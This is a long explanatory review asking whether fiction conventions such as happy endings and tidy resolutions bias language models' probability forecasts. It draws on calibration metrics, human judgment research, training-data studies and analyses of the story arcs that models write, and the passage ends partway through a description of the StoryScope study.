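# Do fiction conventions such as happy endings bias language models' forecasts and risk judgments?

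## What would count as a fiction bias in a forecast?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and generate new text in response to a prompt. People ask them to make predictions, such as whether a company will survive or how risky an operation is, and the models answer with probabilities. Part of the text they learn from is fiction, which follows patterns that real events do not. Heroes usually survive, plots reach a conclusion, and danger is far more common than in everyday life. A model might apply those patterns to questions about the real world, an influence we call carry-over. If that happens, the model's forecasts should be wrong in particular directions. Checking for such errors requires some knowledge of how models produce probabilities and how researchers score them.

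### How a model produces a probability

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data along with the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a shorter run on 100 billion tokens followed to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. The result is a base model, which will continue a detective story if given the opening.

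Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or chat model. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example answers. They then train it to favour the better of two candidate answers, and may also reward it for correct answers that a program can check. The Olmo 3 team turned its base models into a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

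Language models encounter most of their fiction in pretraining, so whether it biases their forecasts depends a good deal on how much post-training leaves in place. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style, but reports experiments that complicate it. Six base models and their chat versions judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and some prompts stated how often each kind of text occurred (the base rate). Base models adjusted their answers less than the stated rate justified, and most chat models adjusted theirs more. Judging authorship is very different from forecasting, but a base rate is also the natural starting point for a forecast. The result suggests that a base model and its chat version could contain the same information about how often something happens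 and still give different probabilities.

The two main ways to get a probability from a model are to read off the probability of the token "Yes" after a question and to ask the model to write a number, such as 70%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also count behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer, as a signal of confidence, and they warn against treating these signals as interchangeable. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read off the token probability. This change alone shifted the calibration gap between token probabilities and written confidence by about as much as the gap itself. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's internal state just after its answer explains variation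 in its written confidence that the token probabilities do not.

The simplest version of the worry about fiction concerns next-token probabilities. A model trained on thousands of rescue stories will give a high probability to a next sentence in which the rescuers arrive in time, and this is correct as a prediction of the text. Only tests on real questions can show whether it also changes the number the model gives when a user asks about a real rescue.

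### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose Model A forecasts whether ten building projects will open on schedule. It gives five of them an 80% chance and the other five a 60% chance. Model B gives every project a probability 40 percentage points lower.

| | Model A | Model B | Opened on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects 1–5 | 80% | 40% | 3 of 5 |
| Projects 6–10 | 60% | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| All ten | 70% on average | 30% on average | 5 of 10 |
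| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.28 | |
| Signed error | +0.20 | −0.20 | |

A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Model A is not calibrated, because 60% of the projects it gave an 80% chance of opening on time did so.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. When Model A forecasts 80%, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for a project that opened on time and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for a late one. When it forecasts 60%, the squared differences are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten squared differences add up to 2.80, for an average of 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Model B has the same score, although its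 errors are in the opposite direction.

Signed error, the average forecast minus the actual frequency, shows the direction of the error. It is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 for Model A and 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 for Model B. Since opening on time is the good outcome, Model A shows optimism bias and Model B shows pessimism bias. Like the Brier score, the usual calibration measures miss this difference. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) point out in *OptimismBench* that these measures add up the size of errors and drop the sign.

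Ten forecasts are very weak evidence. Even if Model A's probabilities were exactly right and the projects were independent, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that five or fewer of the ten opened on time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models that are now well out of date (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their average signed errors were +0.12, +0.07 and +0.14, so all three overestimated, on average, the chance that the event in question would happen. But that event could be a ceasefire or an invasion. To learn whether the models were too hopeful or too alarmed, we would need to sort the questions by whether "Yes" was a good or bad outcome.

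### Four conventions and the errors they imply

A fiction convention is a regularity of made-up stories. Four of them translate fairly directly into errors that a researcher could look for.

| Convention | Error in forecasts | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Happy endings | Good outcomes get too high a probability | Will the patient recover? |
| Success for the central character | The person at the centre of the question gets better odds than other people in the same position | Will this founder's company last five years? |
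| Tidy resolution | Events get too high a probability of finishing completely and on time | Will the two sides sign a final agreement by June? |
| Frequent dramatic events | Vivid dangers get too high a probability | Will there be a fatal accident on the expedition? |

Medical dramas combine happy endings with dramatic emergencies. *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* covers 106 resuscitations in series such as *Grey's Anatomy* and *Chicago Med*, of which 55.7% followed an injury. Among screen patients whose hearts stopped for medical reasons, 32% survived with good neurological function, compared with 6.9% in a US registry. Age may explain part of the gap, since 8.5% of the screen patients were elderly, compared with 51.1% of the real ones. The size of the gap also depends on where the real arrests happened. *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in “The Pitt”* puts real survival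 at about 10% after a cardiac arrest outside hospital and about 25% after one inside. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* separated the two settings and still found 43.3% survival on screen for arrests in hospital, compared with 17.4% in Brazilian patient studies. Such plots would reach a language model as text, in scripts, episode summaries or fan fiction.

A model that absorbed both patterns would overestimate the probability that a healthy man will have a cardiac arrest this year and the probability that he would recover from one. The two errors would have opposite effects on its forecast of whether he will be alive in December. Such errors can also cancel out completely in an average. If a model overrates five happy outcomes by 20 points and five disasters by 20 points, its average signed error towards "Yes" is +0.20, but its average signed error towards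 things turning out well is zero.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *forecasting through fiction* shows the same conflict in plot. In its story, people called the Thinkers do not yet know how to give a machine fully human goals. The post asks readers how they would expect the plot to go, rather than what would happen in real life. It predicts that the Thinkers will fail, because stories punish hubris and success would be dull. A reader who expects a happy ending would predict that they succeed. "Fiction bias" therefore predicts nothing until someone names the convention, and a researcher who names it only after seeing the results can explain any error.

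The convention about central characters could bias a forecast toward either success or disaster. Protagonists may win more often than real people do, but they also suffer more than their share of catastrophes. *This is the End*, a study of death in popular films, found that the person who died in a film's main death-related event was most often the main character or someone the main character loved. A fair test would ask a model about the same undertaking twice, once with a given person at its centre and once with that person in the background, and compare both probabilities with how such undertakings turn out in reality.

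Questions that close early can skew a test for tidy resolution. A question like "Will the treaty take effect by 2030?" can usually close early only if the answer is yes. If a researcher grades every question that has closed so far, the sample will contain too many yeses, and a model that overrates prompt endings will look better than it should. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on 2,018 Metaculus events. Only 35 of them had a scheduled date still in the future, but including those 35 raised the frequency of positive outcomes at given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

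*Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film* found that on-screen deaths from causes outside the ten leading real ones outnumber on-screen deaths from heart disease by a factor of more than 800. The distortion in the source material can therefore be huge, but the resulting error in a forecast could still look tiny. If a disaster strikes in 1% of cases and a model puts it at 5%, the model exaggerates the danger fivefold, but its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.04² = 0.0016. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note more generally that skill on very rare events barely affects an average Brier score compared with skill on questions near 50%. For dramatic dangers, the ratio of forecast to base rate is more informative than the Brier score.

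### From the page to the forecast

A fiction convention carries over into forecasts only if it appears in the training text, the model learns it from that text, and the model then applies it to questions about the real world. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. For example, a model could end every story it writes happily and still give realistic odds that a company will survive.

Nonfiction can follow the same conventions as fiction, so counting novels is not enough to find those conventions in a text collection. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measure narrativity, the degree to which a text has features such as agents, events and a setting, on a continuous scale. A true account can rank as high on this scale as an invented one. *the bleeding mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that writers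 of both fiction and nonfiction leave out irrelevant detail. A text predictor may therefore learn that whatever the text mentions will matter later, the principle known as Chekhov's gun. If so, some storylike errors would come from biography and journalism as much as from novels, and would persist even if novels were removed from the training data.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a model applies fiction conventions outside stories. A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that a model trained on enough different contexts should learn which ones are dense with meaningful detail, and so should have no trouble telling a story from a record of real events. On that view, better models should carry fewer conventions over from stories. *The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, proposes instead that story patterns pass from training text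 into a model's general behaviour, especially in long conversations. It acknowledges that post-training is a confounding factor and that no study it reviewed isolates the mechanism. The review is about drift in conversation, so applying its proposal to forecasts requires a further inference.

### Rival explanations

An error in the predicted direction could also have a cause other than fiction. Paleka and colleagues note that news favours events that occur over events that unsurprisingly did not, so a model could learn from journalism alone to overrate the probability of dramatic events. A model may also tend to agree with a question as worded, although *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "Yes" and others strongly towards "No". Finally, a model's probabilities for an outcome and its opposite may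 not sum to 100%. For example, a model that gives 70% to a project's success and 45% to its failure can look optimistic or pessimistic depending on which answer a researcher scores.

The remaining rival explanation is post-training, which may teach a helpful, encouraging tone that leads a model to give higher odds to whatever the user hopes for. Post-training certainly affects confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but worsened the Brier score by 6.5%. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a base model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. These results count against the simplest form of the fiction hypothesis, that pretraining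 distorts all of a model's probabilities, because base models would then be the worst calibrated. However, the results come from questions with known answers, and such tests could miss a convention that affects only forecasts about people and their plans.

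## Do stories distort people's own forecasts?

Psychologists were studying how stories affect human judgment decades before language models could make forecasts. Most of their experiments test the effect of story form by describing an event with and without a plot around it and comparing the probabilities people give. Fewer studies examine how fiction itself affects what its readers and viewers believe, and the evidence there is much weaker.

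### Adding a plot to an event

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report a survey of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

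Those figures are incompatible. A suspension can happen with an invasion or without one, so:

P(suspension) = P(suspension and invasion) + P(suspension without invasion)

The last term cannot be negative, so the suspension alone must be at least as probable as the suspension with an invasion. This is the conjunction rule, and breaking it is the conjunction fallacy. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 40% of the time. The chance of both is then 0.4%. If a suspension without an invasion has a 0.2% chance, the total chance of a suspension is 0.6%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people imagine the invasion, see how naturally a suspension would follow (the 40%), and let that impression raise their estimate for the pair.

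Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that because each forecaster saw only one version, nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". For the same reason, no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Mentioning an invasion may simply have reminded the second group of a way a suspension could happen that the first group had overlooked.

People do contradict themselves when they see both versions. In the best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Of these students, 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. However, the problem depends on Linda's resemblance to a type of person and has hardly any plot.

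Two other problems from the same paper are more like stories. When 115 students considered a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The researchers then broke the causal link by giving the age to a second, unrelated man, and the error rate fell to 29%. The number of details had not changed, so much of the effect came from the connection between them. In the other problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by probability. When one finding was that he "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked it above drug addiction. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The motive ruled out every other reason for the killing, yet it made the killing seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman conclude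 that judging by resemblance favours "outcomes that make good stories or good hypotheses".

Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory, because if probability means long-run frequency, the theory does not apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. The wording of a question does matter. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65% of students gave the higher figure to the narrower group. Asking instead how many of 100 men fitted each description cut this to 25%, and asking first how many were over 55 cut it to 11%. But forecasters cannot always rephrase a question this way, because a break between two superpowers does not belong to any obvious set of 100 cases. Someone who acted on both Istanbul averages would also pay more for a bet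 on the invasion and suspension than for a bet on the suspension alone, although the second bet wins whenever the first one does.

### Spelling out the possibilities

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account, proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning or any other accident" can therefore seem more likely than "death from an accident". Each description has a level of support, *s*, and the judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Listing the ways an event could happen, which the theory calls unpacking, usually raises the description's support.

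The theory predicts that when people judge three or more outcomes separately, their probabilities can sum to more than 100%. Suppose four outcomes each have a support of 1 when named, but any three of them lumped together as "something else" have a support of only 2. Someone asked about each outcome separately will give it a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and the four answers will sum to 133%. With only two possible outcomes, nothing is lumped together, so the two answers sum to 100%.

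Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found both patterns in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They told 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and asked each physician to judge how likely one possible outcome was.

| Outcome | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
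| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

The physicians overestimated every outcome compared with published rates, including both early death and long survival. They gave too much weight to whatever the question spelled out, rather than being optimistic or pessimistic. When medical students in Toronto judged only whether the same man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, their average estimates were 78% for survival and 21% for death, which sum to 99%.

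On average, the students' probabilities for success and failure summed to 100%. If a language model's probabilities did not, that would be poor evidence that the model had picked up human habits of judgment.

Later experiments found that detail can also make an event seem less likely, when it lists only unlikely ways for the event to happen. A good scenario makes the event seem more likely because its author picks plausible steps.

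For the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios. One exercise was about whether Canada would break up, a live question around the time of a referendum in Quebec. The experts considered branching combinations of election results, referendum results and economic downturns. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities summed to 100% before the exercise and to an average of 158% after it. The total reached 209% for the "foxes", experts who combine many small ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs" with one big theory. Even after the probabilities were adjusted to sum to 100%, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Econlib (2006) adds that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, and quotes Tetlock's explanation that "the images are vivid,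 the plotlines plausible".

Scenarios can also be part of good forecasting. A later forecasting tournament trained some of its participants to develop them, in under an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, counts this training as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their predictions. The scenario lessons covered best and worst cases, but they also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, so the scenarios themselves may not have caused the improvement.

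### Plans as stories

A plan resembles a story in which the planner is the main character and succeeds at the end. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios favours this ending, because a plan succeeds through one chain of likely steps but can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of going well, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance of success (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Someone who pictures the steps one at a time will see that each is likely to go well, and can overlook the 40% chance that at least one fails.

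The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students near the end of their honours theses when they would submit. The students who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Four others had still not finished two semesters later, so the averages understate the delay. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even that date.

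In a second study, students were on average 74% certain of finishing an academic task by the time they predicted, but they finished 37% of the tasks by then. Treated as forecasts, their answers were too high by about 37 percentage points on average.

Story form is a natural explanation, and people's thoughts in a third study were consistent with it. Students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Of their thoughts, 71% were about plans and how the work would go, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past experience. The students who mentioned the past were no more accurate than the rest, but there were so few of them that the study was unlikely to detect a difference.

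In a fourth study, 123 students had to complete a computer assignment. One group first had to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Another group had to recall this too, and then describe a plausible way they could end up finishing the new assignment at their usual time.

| | No instruction | Recalled the past | Recalled it and linked it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
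| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average miss in either direction, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Knowing the base rate had very little effect on the students' predictions until they connected it to the task. Predictions that were too late then balanced those that were too early, but the average size of the error stayed the same. As with the two models forecasting building projects, signed error can change without a change in accuracy.

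The remedy was to have the students write a story in which they finished at their usual time. This counts against the idea that thinking in stories always makes forecasts too hopeful. Students who tell the story of an ordinary week predict a later finish than those who tell the story of a smooth one.

In a fifth study, observers predicting when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past experience and overestimated the time needed instead of underestimating it. This difference fits the story convention that the central character succeeds, since people are more optimistic about their own plans. But it could also arise because observers know less about the other person's week and have less reason to want an early finish.

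### Optimism without a plot

People can be optimistic without imagining any sequence of events. Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980) asked more than 250 college students to compare their own chances of 42 events, such as liking their job or having a drinking problem, with their classmates' chances. The students read no scenario and made no plan, yet on average they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones.

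Most people can be right to say that their risk is below average. If a disease strikes 5% of people, and everyone knew who would get it, 95% would be correct to say so. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 how such uneven risks, combined with coarse rating scales, can make a group of unbiased people look optimistic. Buehler and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare people's predictions with the dates when they actually finished.

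They also distinguish the planning fallacy from Weinstein's kind of optimism. Their students were realistic about such tasks in general and optimistic only about the task at hand. In a classroom survey, they reported finishing about two-thirds of earlier projects later than expected. One would expect this pattern if people set aside their record and think through a plan, but not if they were simply optimistic in general.

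*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* offers another explanation, based on motives. It proposes that people enjoy believing a task will be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The model fits existing experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. Story form alone does not obviously explain why money should matter, although a reward for speed might also make people concentrate harder on their plans. Both explanations can be true, because wanting to finish early could influence which story a person tells.

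### What people take from fiction

None of these experiments exposed anyone to a novel or a film, but Elizabeth Marsh and several colleagues did use fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), students read short stories containing information about the real world and later took a general knowledge test. They used what they had read to answer the questions, which helped them when the stories were accurate but also led them to repeat the stories' mistakes. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students about errors in the stories did not reduce their reliance on them. Neither did giving them easier stories, which should have left more attention for spotting mistakes. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) found that prior knowledge did not protect people from picking up mistakes, even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest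 level of confidence.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that people simply ignore the content of fiction because they know it is invented. Still, people do not generally confuse novels with the news. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that keeping the two apart must involve other mechanisms besides remembering where information came from.

A false statement in a story also differs from a fiction convention. A reader can pick up a false claim from one sentence, but would have to infer from many plots that heroes survive more often than real people do. The Marsh experiments did not test whether readers make that inference.

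Research on television addresses this question more directly, but its methods are much weaker. From the 1970s, George Gerbner and colleagues argued that television gradually "cultivates" beliefs that match what is on screen. In their surveys, heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to overestimate their chances of being involved in violence. Critics replied that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in other ways. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald (1979) surveyed Toronto neighbourhoods and found that the link between viewing and fear of crime largely disappeared once they took local crime into account. Paul Hirsch (1980) reanalysed national survey data of the kind Gerbner's team had used and found that little of the association remained after he controlled for several factors at once. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan (1997) combined two decades of cultivation studies and found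 an average correlation of about 0.09. Even if television causes all of that correlation, it explains less than 1% of the variation in people's beliefs.

Markus Appel's *Fictional Narratives Cultivate Just-World Beliefs* (2008) compared fiction viewing with total television viewing in surveys in Germany and Austria. People who watched more fiction believed more strongly that people get what they deserve, while people who watched more television overall were more likely to see the world as mean and dangerous. The first result is the closest evidence that people draw a lesson from happy endings, and together the results suggest that fiction and television as a whole could bias forecasts in opposite directions. But the results are correlations, and people who already believe in a just world may prefer stories that fit that belief. Neither belief is a probability, so researchers can't score it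 for accuracy as they would a forecast.

Resuscitation allows a clearer comparison, and an early study found the same kind of gap between television and real hospitals as the newer studies of medical dramas. For *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television*, Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996) watched 97 episodes of *ER*, *Chicago Hope* and *Rescue 911*, which included 60 resuscitations. About 75% of the patients were alive immediately afterwards, and 67% appeared to survive until they left hospital. Long-term survival in the medical literature of the time ranged from 6.5% to 15% for cardiac arrests in hospital and from 2% to 30% for those outside it. As with the newer dramas, differences in age and cause of arrest may explain part of the gap.

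*Rescue 911* re-enacted real emergencies, so it was not fiction. Producers can create the same overly optimistic picture from true events by choosing the ones that ended well. The study also measured only what appeared on screen. To show an effect on forecasts, researchers would need to ask viewers to estimate survival probabilities, then separate television's influence on those estimates from that of other sources.

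### Evidence, or a way to decide

Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) argues that forecasters should give stories no weight as examples of what happens. An author chooses events because they suit the story, so a film about a robot uprising is not evidence about real machines. A story must also pick one outcome at every turn, while a forecast should spread probability over many. A screenwriter who thinks an invention has a 20% chance of working must still show it either working or failing. Yudkowsky also worries that people who know a film is fictional will still start their forecasts from it and adjust too little.

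Readers in the Marsh experiments learned both true and false facts from the stories, which supports that worry but complicates the advice. A novel by a surgeon may describe an operation accurately but would still be a poor guide to how often patients survive, because the author chooses the outcome for reasons other than accuracy.

In *Conviction Narrative Theory* (2023), Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett defend narrative thinking under radical uncertainty, when nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities. They propose that people adopt a narrative that seems to explain the facts, use it to imagine possible futures, and choose according to how they feel about those futures. For example, someone deciding whether to start a company in a new industry has no base rates to consult, but a convincing narrative makes it possible to act.

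The theory is mainly about making choices, and a narrative can help someone decide without giving accurate odds. Forecasting questions are also easier in part because the possible outcomes and the date are already specified, as in "Will this company still be trading in five years?" For that question, company records also provide at least a rough base rate. Narratives are more useful earlier, when someone is working out which questions to ask.

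### What could pass from people to models

A language model learns from text by people who make all these errors. Its training data include hopeful project plans, detailed political scenarios and confident predictions that turned out wrong. It could learn from these to rate a coherent plot as more probable than its ending alone, so fiction is only one possible source of the conjunction fallacy in a model.

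The same text includes much that individual forecasters neglect. *Backward planning* notes that researchers have found people underestimating completion times across personal, academic and work-related tasks, and accounts of late projects are common in journalism and history. Unlike a student, a model has no late essays of its own to explain away. When a user asks when they will finish a thesis, the model is closer to the position of Buehler's observers, who erred towards pessimism.

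A language model does not look forward to an easy week or feel embarrassed by a missed deadline. If human optimism comes mainly from such motives, models should show it only to the extent that they imitate optimistic writing or that post-training rewards them for encouraging answers.

The wording of a question could bring back some of the optimism. Users often describe their plans much like the students in Buehler's third study did, with many steps and hardly any obstacles. A model that relies heavily on the prompt would then base its forecast on the planner's story. One test would be to describe the same project twice, once as a plan in the owner's words and once as a case in a list of similar projects with known completion dates. A model that predicts an earlier finish from the plan would repeat the human error, whether it learned the habit from novels or from project proposals.

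## Do models learn happy and tidy endings from the fiction they read?

A fiction convention can affect a forecast only if it appears in the training text and the model learns it. Researchers have measured how much of that text is narrative and, separately, how some kinds of fiction end. They have also collected tens of thousands of stories written by models, which show the conventions models follow when asked for fiction. The cause of those conventions is harder to establish, because a model's stories reflect both its pretraining text and its later training as an assistant.

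### How much of the training text is fiction

Fiction makes up a small share of the documents in at least one recent training set. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, report that about 33 million of the 3.89 billion documents (0.85%) used to pretrain OLMo 3 are labeled "Literature". The share of words could be much higher, since a novel can be hundreds of times as long as a web page, but the label also covers some nonfiction.

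Developers can also give books extra weight in training. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's figures for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Two collections of books supplied 13% of the available tokens but 16% of those used in training, and OpenAI did not explain what the collections contained. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) describes Books3, a collection of about 183,000 books that Meta used. By some estimates, a third of them, or roughly 60,000, are fiction, ranging from work by Nobel Prize winners to fantasy novels set in game worlds.

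Counting books misses stories told elsewhere, so Johnson and colleagues measured narrativity, or how story-like a text is, in three-sentence passages from Dolma. Dolma is an open collection of 3 trillion tokens that includes web pages, news, books, Wikipedia and Reddit posts. They used classifiers to score about 13 million passages on 12 features, such as how much a passage shows events through a character's eyes, how central conflict is, and how clearly it establishes a time and place. They checked the classifiers against hand-labelled passages and named the resulting dataset NarraDolma.

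On average, these passages contain little of any character's experience. The five features that concern characters score near the bottom of their 1-to-5 scale, even though the researchers over-sampled narrative, drawing about three-quarters of the passages from text that an earlier classifier had rated as probably narrative. Because of this over-sampling, they warn that their averages do not apply to Dolma as a whole.

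The differences between sources are more informative. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, score high on conflict and character viewpoint but low on establishing when events happen. Wikipedia shows the reverse pattern. Texts within each source also vary widely, and creative writing is among the most varied categories, so adding more of it to a training set would not add just one kind of story.

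Many Reddit posts are people's accounts of their own lives, so Reddit's high scores are not a sign of fiction. Text about crime and law scores high on conflict but low on character viewpoint, as one might expect of a news report.

NarraDolma also contains no information about endings. One feature records how central a change in someone's situation is, but it doesn't distinguish a good change, such as a lottery win, from a bad one, such as a bankruptcy. The three-sentence passages also rarely show how a story turns out. The researchers didn't test whether narrative text changes what a model does, but they suggest doing so by training models on different mixtures of text.

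A model could learn separate conventions for fiction and true stories only if the two differ detectably. Underwood's *How predictable is fiction?* reports a rough test on 32 novels and 32 biographies, in which a simple statistical model had to identify which of two 1,000-word passages from the same book came first. Such a model can reach about 65% accuracy on novels, compared with 50% for guessing, but it did little better than guessing on biographies.

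Some of the likely clues concern plot, such as words about guilt and jail, which tend to come late in a novel. Others are purely linguistic, such as the change from "a mysterious old man" to "the old man" once readers have met him. From page to page, the novels appeared less predictable than the biographies. Underwood calls the work exploratory, but it suggests that novels have a recognisable overall shape that biographies mostly lack.

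### How often fiction ends happily

Good estimates of how often published fiction ends happily are hard to find. In *Analyzing Features for the Detection of Happy Endings in German Novels*, Jannidis, Reger and colleagues (2016) labelled 212 novels, mostly from the 19th century, by reading plot summaries or the endings themselves. According to *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018), they counted an ending as happy if the main characters' situation improved towards the end or was good throughout. Exactly half of the novels met this definition. But the researchers used the novels to train and test a classifier, for which an even split is convenient, so this share is no guide to how often novels in general end happily.

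Their classifier used the emotional words in the text to identify happy endings. It scored 73% on a measure that combines how many happy endings it found with how often it was right, compared with about 50% for guessing. It failed on *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, whose happy ending is only about 250 words long. A simpler version did worse than guessing on most tests with novels published after 1848. The tone of the last pages is therefore an unreliable sign of what happens to the characters.

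*Letting Emotions Flow* (2018) relies on tone alone. It found more positive than negative words in the last part of books (average scores of 0.888 and 0.599) and concluded that writers prefer happy endings. But positive words outnumber negative ones in most English writing, so a better test would compare the end of each book with its earlier chapters.

In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* (2016), Andrew Reagan and colleagues measured how happy the words were from beginning to end in 1,327 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg. Three of the six common shapes end on a rise: a steady rise, a fall followed by a rise, and a rise, fall and second rise. The other three are their mirror images and end on a fall. Two of these falling shapes were among the most successful by download count. Older fiction, at least, has a strong tradition of unhappy endings for a model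 to learn from.

Films provide the clearest rate of happy endings, because people judged the characters' fortunes instead of counting words. For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with training in English or experience in story analysis to sort Wikipedia synopses of recent English-language films into seven arcs. The four arcs that end with the main character doing well accounted for 71% of the films. The researchers left out the best-known films to reduce the chance that a model had memorised the plots, so the figure may not hold for blockbusters.

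Happy endings in 71% of stories would make a forecaster too optimistic only where good outcomes are rarer in reality than in stories. Resuscitation, for example, succeeds more often in medical dramas than in real life. But many real undertakings, including most routine operations, succeed more than 71% of the time.

### The stories that models write

Tian and colleagues also had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write a synopsis to match each film. They gave the model the film's title, opening situation and genre, with identifying details changed. The same annotators then classified the plots it wrote.

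| How the main character's fortunes change | Films | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Fall, then rise | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| Fall and rise, twice | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| Rise, fall, rise | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| **All that end well** | **71.2%** | **94.1%** |
| Fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Rise, then fall | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| **All that end badly** | **28.8%** | **5.9%** |

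GPT-4 used the films' most common arc, a fall followed by a recovery, even more often than the films did, in over half of its plots. It also placed the major setback and the climax earlier, and its stories were less tense, especially in the second half. Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had pushed GPT-4 towards positive text. They did not compare it with a model that lacked this training, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

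In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer stories. They took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story, including its own. On a sample, its answers agreed well with people's.

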